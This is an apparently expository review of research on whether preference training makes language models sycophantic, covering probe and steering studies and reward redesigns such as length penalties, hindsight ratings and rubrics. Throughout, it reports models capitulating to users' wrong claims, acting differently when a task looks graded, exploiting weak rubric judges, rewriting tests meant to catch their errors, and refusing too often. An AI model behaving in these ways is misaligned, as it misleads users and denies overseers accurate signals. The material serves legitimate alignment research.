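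Models may also recognize that an unfamiliar test is a test. For example, the model that Anthropic trained on reward hacks behaved differently when a task looked graded. Many moral scenarios look artificial, with two neatly opposed values and a request for a verdict. An assistant that has learned to be careful with such scenarios may respond to them consistently, but not when a real user mentions the same problem in passing.

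Researchers could also vary whether a prompt looks like a test, which is another irrelevant cue. In the library example, they would submit all four combinations of merit and pride twice, once as a numbered item in an evaluation and once in an ordinary conversation about a town newsletter. If pride changed the responses only in the conversation, the evaluation would have missed the behaviour that affects users.

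### Whether approval is responsible

Most of these experiments use finished commercial models, so they can show that a model responds to the order of arguments or to a user's confidence, but not whether approval-based training caused it to.

Researchers still often suggest approval-based training as the cause. *MoReBench* found that models reasoned better within some moral theories than others, notably utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and says this might be a side effect of popular training methods. MINT Lab's review calls RLHF the likely source. Neither compares these models with models trained differently, and the same theories are also prominent in the books and articles used for pretraining.

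Another result in the review fits the theory of approval-based training better. Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models dilemmas about which people a self-driving car should spare. GPT-4's preferences were nearly absolute where human preferences were moderate. Strong optimization of a slight preference among raters would have this effect. But a model that always gives its most probable answer would also look absolute, even if its probabilities matched the human split.

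The history of these systems doesn't settle the matter either. In Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, a researcher recalls that early systems performed so badly that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless until instruction-tuning. Instruction-tuning plausibly made the ability usable, but it can involve imitation, approval or both, and during the same years the models also grew larger and were trained on more text.

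A better test would give the same essays to the base model, the SFT model and the preference-trained model. Suppose preference training left the effect of merit at 37.5 points but raised the effect of pride from 10 points to 22.5. It would then have made the assistant more responsive to pride without making it a better judge of essays. If both effects rose, the training would have strengthened both the skill and the shortcut. The researchers would also have to allow for differences in confidence, for example by comparing the effects where the models are equally confident.

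The base model may not write a review when asked. Researchers could give it a few worked examples, or compare the probabilities it assigns to "the argument is sound" and "the argument is flawed". They would have to use the same method at every stage, or a change of format could be mistaken for a change of competence. If an assistant approved of more flawed essays, they would still need evidence from inside the network to tell whether it had stopped detecting the flaws or just stopped mentioning them.

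## Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can look inside the network to find out whether an assistant missed the flaw in the library essay or noticed it but left it out of the review. In open models, they can record and change the internal activity.

A language model processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform each token's activation separately. The model uses the last token's activation in the final layer to pick the next token.

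### Probes, steering and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For the library essay, researchers could record the activations on many sound and flawed essays, then choose weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for flawed essays and low for sound ones. If the probe also works on new essays, the activations contain information that separates the two groups, though that information may not be the flaw itself. For example, deleting the decisive evidence also makes an essay shorter, so the probe could be relying on length.

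The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. Steering adds such a direction while the model is running:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α subtracts the direction. If adding the "flawed" direction makes reviews more critical, the later layers must respond to it. But any disturbance can change an answer, so a good experiment also includes random directions of the same strength.

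Researchers use circuit analysis to find the components of a model that compute an answer. In a method called activation patching, they replace the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output on a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. The components that affect the answer most make up the circuit for the task.

### Directions for giving in to a cue

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used probes and steering on five families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, an irrelevant argument for it, or a made-up earlier reply in which the assistant had chosen it. For each cue, they averaged the activations on questions where the model gave in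 and subtracted the average for questions where it kept the right answer.

They tested the resulting direction on datasets they had not used to find it. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a question where the model gave in scores higher than one where it did not, so 0.5 is chance. The average was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Subtracting the direction, at a strength that left at least 90% of correct answers intact, restored the right answer in 7–20% of the cases where a model had given in, compared with under 5% for a random direction. So the direction does influence answers, but subtracting it at that strength left most of the errors in place.

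Four of the five base models almost never gave in. The Llama base model gave in 11 times, compared with about 5,950 times for the finished assistant. The Qwen2.5 base model was the exception, giving in more often than its finished assistant. Earlier Qwen assistants generated some of its pretraining data, which may explain this.

To test whether the other four base models had an unused version of the direction, Gupta and colleagues used a base model's activations to predict which questions the assistant would give in on. This worked fairly well for explicit suggestions by the user (0.70, against 0.54 when they removed the suggestion from the prompts), but barely worked for five other cues (0.54 against 0.52). The researchers conclude that post-training strengthens the signal three- to fivefold. This factor is doubtful because they used different baselines for the two kinds of model, and because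 they used the base model's activations to predict another model's behaviour. For explicit suggestions, the probes scored 0.83 in the assistants and 0.70 in the base models, a much smaller difference than the factor suggests.

In OLMo 2, most of the change came before preference training. The rate of giving in rose from 5% to 58% during SFT, and by then the probes worked as well as in the finished model. This is only one model family, and its SFT data may again have passed on habits from earlier assistants.

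The directions also differed. Cosine similarity compares two directions on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the direction for a user's suggestion and the one for a made-up earlier reply ranged from −0.25 in Llama to 0.40 in Gemma. In Qwen, though, four of the cues had closely related directions (0.72 to 0.85). So in at least some models, approval can't be strengthening a single trait of agreeableness that explains all these errors.

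### Capitulation in the attention heads

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) examines whether Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B give in when a user doubts their answers. After the models answered questions from TruthfulQA, the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Probes distinguished cases where the model gave in from cases where it held firm with up to 99.6% accuracy in Gemma. Some of this accuracy may come from wording, because the probes' examples appear to include the model's second answer, which often began with an apology when the model gave in.

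The researchers then steered different parts of the network away from giving in. The table shows the share of correct first answers that the models dropped.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
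| Probe direction in MLP layers | 43.9% | 44.4% |

The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that is the right number, Gemma dropped 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Llama dropped 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, an improvement too large to easily be chance.

A direction that probes can read is not always useful for control. In Gemma's MLP layers, probes were up to 97% accurate, but steering along their directions did not reduce capitulation. Similarly, a head's attention pattern may not show how much the head affects the model's answers. Genadi and colleagues found that the heads most associated with capitulation attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's own apology. But in a related experiment, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that removing the head whose attention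 shifted most in response to a sycophantic persona barely changed the model's answers.

Genadi and colleagues also tried a "truthful" direction from earlier research. In Gemma, steering along it made both the first and second answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often the model capitulated. Getting a fact right and sticking to it under pressure therefore seem to depend on partly separate mechanisms, so training could improve one without the other.

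In this paper's tables, "Base" means the model without steering, and the apologetic replies almost certainly came from finished assistants. Yao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that small base models give in to a bare objection about half the time, but it almost certainly doesn't show this. That leaves less reason to doubt that base models rarely capitulate.

### Whether the correct answer survives

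If approval-based training only changes what a model says, the correct answer should still be readable inside the model when its output agrees with a mistaken user. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) concludes that the network erases that answer.

Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered questions from medical licensing exams, with a hint that someone, ranging from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician, favoured a wrong answer. The physician's hint reduced accuracy from roughly 60% to 15% in Llama, 29% in Qwen and 34% in Gemma, while the student's had much less effect.

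Joswin and colleagues trained probes on prompts without a hint to read the correct answer's letter from the model's activations, then applied them to prompts with a hint. When Gemma followed the physician, the probes' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28 of 42, well below the 25% expected by chance with four options. Because a more flexible, non-linear probe also failed, they infer that the hint had overwritten the correct answer rather than moved it elsewhere.

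The probes may have learned to read the answer the model was about to give instead of the correct answer. The two are the same when a model gets a question right, so a probe trained on such questions could learn either. On questions where the model followed the hint, its coming answer is wrong by definition, and a probe that reads that answer would score far below chance. The timing fits this explanation. According to *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026), the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 8B's answer is readable jumps from 32% to 71% between layers 14 and 15. In Joswin and colleagues' experiment, the hinted answer overtook the correct one in that model at layer 17.

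One of their examples is also evidence against erasure. When asked about a patient with untreated diabetes, Gemma correctly reasoned that the urine would have low pH and low bicarbonate, with or without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that listed high bicarbonate. The knowledge still appeared in the written reasoning but did not determine the answer. In another example, Qwen changed the medical facts to suit the hint, attributing a caramel-like odour to the wrong disease. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so we don't know which kind is more common.

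*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) shows how a readout can fail while the judgment is still present. Models had to express the same judgment in three ways: by answering an ordinary yes-or-no question, by answering a negated question, and by answering when "No" meant correct. Halfway through the network, one readout had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.79 in all three cases. Near the end, it reached 0.81 for the ordinary question but only 0.63 to 0.65 for the others. A method that separated the judgment from how it was expressed still reached 0.80 on the negated question in the final layer. These prompts did not involve pressure from a user. Applying the same method to the physician's hints would be a fairer test of erasure than a probe for letters.

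*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) suggests a third possibility, in which the model never settles on the correct answer. When a user stated a wrong opinion before the question, seven models agreed with it 64% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the preference for the user's answer became dominant around layer 19, and the strong preference for the correct answer that normally develops in the later layers did not appear. Here too, the study measured preferences among the four answer letters, so the model might still have had the relevant knowledge in another form.

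The two studies disagree about the effect of authority. Wang and colleagues found that the user's claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. Joswin and colleagues reply that these users described their own expertise, often in a field unrelated to the question. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) supports an effect, since models followed a wrong note more often when its source sounded more authoritative. Models may give more weight to a third party's credentials than to those a user claims.

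### Changes in knowledge and changes in answers

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares what probes could read inside models with the models' answers, before and after post-training. It covers six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and two kinds of judgment that do not involve pleasing anyone.

The first judgment was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and some models rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average. The second judgment was whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. These models already had most of what they needed to understand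 negation before post-training, although their answers alone would suggest that they learned it during post-training.

To find out where the weights had changed, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another. In the two model families with checkpoints from every stage, authorship judgments changed during SFT, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the change was in the activations for the question, not in those for the text itself. This suggests that post-training mainly altered how the model uses what it has read when it processes the question. However, the activations for the statements also contributed to the improvement on negation, strongly in one model.

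A training experiment in the same paper shows that a small amount of data can change answers in this way. Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to 20,000 ordinary training conversations. The model became better at recognizing AI-written newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it now tended to give the wrong answer on chat messages. It had apparently learned cues that work for news but indicate the opposite in chats. This is a clear case of heuristic competence learned from accurate labels. Labels that recorded approval could have the same effect, and some of them would also be wrong.

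None of this evidence isolates the effect of preference training. The evidence on that stage mostly concerns how strongly models yield to users and in which cases. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* measured how far pressure from a user, compared with a neutral remark, shifted a model's verdict on each of 240 moral scenarios. It then tried to predict the finished model's pattern from earlier checkpoints, after allowing for how each checkpoint responded without pressure. In OLMo 3, the SFT checkpoint removed 53% of the remaining prediction error and the DPO checkpoint removed 92%. Base models usually predicted very little. The difference between the two figures suggests that DPO changed which scenarios the model yielded on, although a checkpoint close to the end of training will naturally resemble the finished model. A training stage can therefore change where a model yields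 even if the average rate of yielding stays the same.

### Directions from early pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* found a sycophancy direction much earlier in training than Gupta and colleagues did. The researchers had OLMo 3 7B continue stories about a character with a given trait and about one with the opposite trait, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories. They could extract such directions after 0.22% of pretraining. The early directions can steer the finished assistant even though their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining is only about 0.3.

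This doesn't contradict Gupta and colleagues' finding that base models rarely follow misleading cues. A model needs some representation of flattery to write about a flatterer, even if it flatters no one itself. The two studies also looked for different directions, one that separates sycophantic characters from candid ones and one that separates questions on which a model gave in from those on which it didn't.

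Steering also can't show how often a model would behave this way on its own. Adding a direction can produce behaviour the model would rarely or never show otherwise, so a successful intervention is weak evidence that training made the behaviour common. After DPO, the early directions had less effect on OLMo 3, and the researchers conclude that this stage suppresses sycophancy. Yet Blank and colleagues found that OLMo 3 capitulated more often after DPO. Both can be true if the training made it harder to push the model into open flattery but taught it to give way when a user objects.

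### What a heuristic looks like as a circuit

Probes and steering find directions, but not the procedure that leads to an answer. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues worked out such a procedure for simple sums in four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B. Approval plays no part in arithmetic, but the study shows how specific a claim about heuristics can be.

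They first used activation patching to find the circuit for prompts like "226 − 68 =". When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the circuit in Llama 3 8B kept 96% of the model's performance by their measure. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the result. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the layer's total) were enough to do this.

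Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of all 31 numbers in that range. If another neuron raised the probability of results that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would satisfy both rules, and a third rule could narrow these to 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this general kind. They call the set a "bag of heuristics" because no step-by-step procedure connects the rules.

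They acknowledge that other researchers found a different mechanism, in which models fine-tuned on addition represent numbers as periodic patterns, but argue that it is only part of the explanation. Millière and Rathkopf also describe small networks that combined two methods of addition, which is another reason not to assume that all models do arithmetic this way. The distinction between the two kinds of competence is also less sharp at this level of detail. Every rule in the example responds to the numbers in the problem, which are what should determine the answer, and enough overlapping rules can give the right answer nearly all the time.

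For the library essay, a comparable analysis would have to find the model components that determine whether the review approves or criticizes. Researchers could then patch in activations from the version with crime figures for comparable towns and, separately, from the version without the author's statement of pride. In a principled reviewer, only the patch from the version with crime figures should affect the verdict. Comparing the circuits before and after preference training would show whether the training had created a new connection between the author's pride and the model's praise or strengthened an existing one.

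None of the studies here comes close to this for a moral or conversational judgement. Most use models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, and all except Genadi and colleagues' work and the persona study mainly measure answers of a single word or letter. A review runs to hundreds of words, and a model may reason at length before writing it. Gupta and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in which models reasoned before answering. They found that the direction for giving in was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one they had found for immediate answers.

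## Experiments that change what is rewarded

If training on approval teaches an assistant to rely on cues, training it on a different signal should change what it learns. Researchers have penalized a cue, shown raters the consequences of an answer, replaced general impressions with checklists, and used programs to check the results. They usually present these changes as remedies, but each is also an experiment. If a remedy teaches a better skill, the assistant should improve on tasks and by standards not used in training. If the assistant only learns to rely on another cue, the targeted cue will appear less often but something else will get worse.

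### Penalizing length

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest remedy, a penalty for long answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant, with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. GRPO makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. If four reviews of the library essay score 2, 3, 5 and 6, the average is 4, so training reinforces the last two and discourages the first two.

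The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, an answer 50 tokens longer than another needs 4 more points from the reward model to get the same reward after the length penalty. Four models were trained at each of three penalties (λ = 0, 4 and 8), then tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. The models also had to state the probability that each trivia answer was right.

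| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers dropped after an objection | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty worked as intended on length, but the models also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Checking only length and MMLU would have missed these changes. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty must have caused the change. The effect is clear only at λ = 8, and even there the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

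Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that correcting one bias in a reward does not remove the pressure to exploit the reward, so training reinforces another cue that the reward model scores highly. Reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, which already discourages hedging. A penalty on length discourages it further because hedges add words.

That explains the confidence better than the errors. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points, and 15 of those 19 points came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers did not test whether a reward for confidence drove the change. They did not count refusals, which could also have lowered the score. They also didn't train a model on the length penalty alone, so we can't tell whether the reward model's other biases widened the gap or whether pressure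 to be brief was enough.

They do cite a similar result from Miao and colleagues (2025), who used the same kind of penalty with PPO and a different reward model. Those models ended up refusing too often. If the pressure shifts, it may not always shift toward the same behavior.

The trained models did not become significantly more likely to drop correct answers when a user objected, but they already did so more than half the time, which may have left little room for an increase. Greater sycophancy was another plausible result of training because a length penalty might favour replies that endorse the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to Reddit posters whom the community had blamed. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts.

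### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the shift

Developers often check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, for example by counting how often it picks the better answer of a pair. This test can confirm that the scores no longer depend on length. But an assistant trained with the corrected reward will write different answers, and how the correction affects them depends on which features occur together in the starting model's writing.

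Take an invented reward that adds one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. If both features follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy shifts the average of each by β times its covariance with the reward. With β = 1, confidence rises by these amounts, in standard deviations:

| Correlation of length and confidence in the starting model's answers | Original reward | Reward for length removed |
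|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (long answers tend to hedge) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 (long answers tend to be confident) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the reward for length was limiting the rise in confidence. Removing that reward doubles the rise, although the reward for confidence has not changed. In the last row, the same correction makes the assistant less overconfident. A test set written by other models would give the same result in all three cases, because it contains no information about this starting model.

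Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct four starting models that share one reward, one correction and one test set. Training with the corrected reward has a different outcome for each:

| Effect on true quality | Other misleading cues stay the same | Another misleading cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Success | Improvement with a side effect |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

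Every score computable from the test set is identical in the four cases, even if the set records the true quality of each answer. Adding more answers or more kinds of answer does not help distinguish the cases. Training or selecting with the reward before and after the correction, then measuring both quality and other cues in the resulting answers, does help. However, this can only rule out a shift to the cues that someone thought to measure.

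The theorem shows that fixed tests can mislead, but they can still be useful on average. In an experiment the researchers cite, which used ten reward models, benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with that of PPO. A developer choosing among reward models would do better with such a benchmark than without one.

They also surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. None reported enough to show that a bias had been removed without another replacing it. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the survey's own re-tests. Twelve reported better quality in the trained model's answers but did not track enough other cues, and the remaining 13 did not isolate or measure the effect on quality. Many of the 25 methods without a recorded failure may work well, but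 the published measurements are not enough to tell.

The re-tests gave mixed results. A correction by Huang and colleagues (2025) cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 across all answers to a set of prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. This within-prompt correlation is the one that affects users, because best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The correction also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems from 71.5% to 67.9% with one reward model. Fein and colleagues (2026) did better by removing a direction for length from the reward model's activations. Their method weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models tested, and improved the selected answers to general requests with four of them. The minimal penalty on agreement that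 Shapira and colleagues derived also corrects a single cue, and would need the same kind of check.

### Judging an answer by its consequences

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) changed what raters know when they judge, whereas a penalty corrects a reward after raters have given it. A rater who scores advice straight after a conversation has to predict whether the advice will turn out well, and the advice can influence that prediction. For example, a chatbot that exaggerates a television's quality makes the customer expect a good purchase.

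The method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses a language model to simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result, and shows this to the rater before they give feedback. The simulated facts must not come from the chatbot's own claims. If the chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution and the simulation relies on that claim, the exaggeration still wins approval. A simulation that uses the product data would show a disappointed customer instead. Mistakes in the simulation matter less as long as they do not depend on what the chatbot wrote, because the chatbot then gains nothing by distorting the facts.

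The rater also needs to see enough of what happens later. According to a theorem in the paper, the steps a rater doesn't see can shift a comparison by at most γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). Here N is the number of simulated steps, each step has γ times the weight of the one before, and the value of a step lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 when the rater sees no simulated steps, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50.

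In the main experiment, a simulated shopper with a specific requirement chose among three products. Each had a price and eight features, and only the chatbot could see the features. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both shopper and rater. Liang and colleagues measured true utility separately from satisfaction. True utility was −1 if the shopper bought a product that did not meet the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so a shopper who spent $1,800 when a suitable television cost $1,500 scored 0.83.

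Training Llama 2 7B on immediate ratings with PPO produced an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but a utility of −0.71, which means shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight ratings produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model ran the simulation.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with chatbots trained in the two ways, this time using Llama 3 8B and DPO. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the chatbot again and decided whether to return the item.

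| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were practically the same, so a developer who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

Training also affected performance on tasks unrelated to shopping. On HaluEval, where a model decides whether an answer contains made-up information, Llama 3 8B judged about 57% of the question-answering cases correctly before training. Training on immediate ratings reduced this to 50%, the level of guessing, while hindsight ratings left it at 58%. On a second benchmark, TrustLLM, average accuracy in tests of hallucination fell from 44% to 43% with immediate ratings and rose to 50% with hindsight ratings. The differences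 in sycophancy were small. A tactic that only helps sell televisions would not help with any of these tests, so the chatbot seems to have learned something more general about accuracy. On HaluEval, though, hindsight ratings mainly avoided the harm done by immediate ratings.

The experiment favoured the method because a requirement such as 8K resolution makes the outcome easy to check. It may also have let the chatbot avoid bad ratings by talking customers out of a purchase, since people in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing further. The utility of 0.43 suggests that this was not its main strategy, because buying nothing scores 0.

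For the library essay, hindsight might mean showing the rater a simulated reply in which an editor asks what happened to crime in other towns. That would show the rater that the review was uncritical, but only if the simulator generated that question.

### Rewards from a checklist

Few simulators could predict the results of an essay, a diagnosis or a piece of advice. Rubrics are meant to improve the reward signal without such predictions. Instead of scoring an answer on a general impression, a judging model marks each criterion on a list as met or unmet. This can fail if the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or if the list omits something important.

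Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they counted how many of the criteria newly credited by the training judge were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models.

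With the weak judge, the share of false credits rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its initial gain by the end of training, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

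The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose a criterion for the library essay requires the review to name the missing comparison with other towns and explain why it matters. A judge might accept a review that names the comparison without explaining why it matters. It might also infer both points from a review that says only that the evidence "could be stronger", or accept a review that mentions other towns in a different context. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weak one, but only about a seventh as often.

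A better judge did not solve the second problem. Even after training with the strong judge, frontier models that saw the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while those that didn't see it preferred the original model's. Lamparth and colleagues report that, in the same experiments, about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something. They also report that judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less correct, concise and relevant.

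### How the points are added up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this failure to how rubric rewards are calculated. The reward is normally a weighted sum, so an answer that misses the decisive point can make up for it by meeting several easy criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. The coverage test uses detailed rubrics like those used in training. The appropriateness test uses criteria written by physicians and held out from training, such as whether a referral to emergency care is easy to find.

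| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When told "My baby has a fever", the model trained on a weighted sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both the physicians' criteria. The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

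The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a rubric for the library essay has four equally weighted criteria, two of which are naming the missing comparison and explaining why it matters. Under a weighted sum, naming the comparison is always worth 25% of the reward. If the two criteria form a group worth 50%, naming the comparison earns nothing without the explanation. Learning to name it is then worth 10% on average (50% × 20%) to a model that includes the explanation 20% of the time, and 45% to a model that includes it 90% of the time. ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

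Several controls support the claim that the sum caused the loss in appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% left appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the main cause. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers from the same rubric data left appropriateness above its starting level. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. But asking the judge for one overall score based on the whole list recovered nearly 40%, so a general impression was no worse than strict grouping in this test.

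Even with ProRubric, appropriateness stayed well below its level before training. The researchers see this as a trade-off, because the untrained model scored higher by giving cautious answers that failed most of the detailed requirements. A language model assigned all the scores using the physicians' criteria, and no clinician judged the answers.

Results in other fields are more encouraging. Two judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers in creative and practical writing, and usually preferred them in dialogue. Training on science rubrics with the ordinary weighted sum also raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 41.1% to 44.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPQA has known answers and its scoring gives no credit for naming extra items, so these gains are evidence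 that the models improved at science as well as giving fuller answers. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the same scores by 5 and 12 points.

Other groups are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. Revision can close an unforeseen loophole, but only if someone or something recognizes the exploit as an error.

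### Written principles

A principle can cover cases that the writers of a checklist did not foresee. Constitutional AI uses such principles to judge answers, while deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, trains a model to recall written policies and reason about them before it answers. Including the reason for a principle should help a model apply it to new cases. For example, "mention serious flaws" would apply equally to an essay and a birthday speech, but adding "because the author will rely on the review" implies that the model can be gentler with the speech.

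The judge limits what such training can achieve. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that AI feedback passes on the judging model's blind spots and preferences, and that the model in training can learn to cater to them. For example, a principle about flawed arguments will not improve reviews of the library essay if the judge overlooks the missing comparison.

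Two of the rubric experiments also tested whether a model can learn a written standard well enough to follow it without seeing the text. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable the same answers were without it. An increase in this probability meant that the model was behaving more as if it had read the rubric. The measure correlated closely with the frontier panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). When the weak judge was used for training, the measure stopped improving midway through, although the reward kept rising. The model apparently learned the standard at first and then mainly learned to satisfy the judge.

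*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a more direct attempt, in which a model with the rubric in its prompt taught a copy without it. The copy's average over seven benchmarks fell from 39.2 to 36.6 for the smaller model and from 44.0 to 37.6 for the larger one. This run had a smaller budget for generating answers than the others, so it may understate what the method can do. Each rubric also listed requirements for a single prompt and gave no reasons for them, so the experiment did not test the main idea behind deliberative alignment.

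### Rewards for checked results

Verifiable rewards do not depend on a judge's taste. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all the unit tests, the programs became more correct. The skill also had to be fairly general, because it is hard to pass dozens of varied tests on a new problem with code that only looks correct.

The main weakness of such checks, according to Wang and colleagues, is that they separate process from outcome. A checker that examines only the final number gives the same reward to a valid derivation and to a lucky guess with an invented derivation. Suppose that careful reasoning gives the right answer to 70% of the training problems, and that guessing from the type of problem is right 75% of the time. Training will then favour guessing, and the weakness will appear only on other types of problem. The survey also lists cases where a model tampers with the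 check itself, for instance by rewriting the tests meant to catch its errors.

Better scores after such training do not prove that the checks taught the skill. Mahmoud and colleagues cite research in which training produced substantial gains with spurious rewards. In that case, the training must have brought out an ability that the model already had. To attribute gains to the checks, researchers need to compare the trained model with one trained on uninformative rewards, as well as with one that had no such training.

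Other parts of an assistant's behaviour can also change during training with verifiable rewards. OLMo 3's agreement with users' political opinions rose sharply during this stage, and nobody has explained why.

### Better skill or a different shortcut

Evidence supports both readings. Hindsight ratings improved chatbots on tests unrelated to shopping, science rubrics raised accuracy on questions with known answers, and full unit tests produced more correct programs. A model that had merely swapped one cue for another should not show these gains. But the length penalty and the medical rubrics improved the measure researchers were watching and worsened one they might easily have left out.

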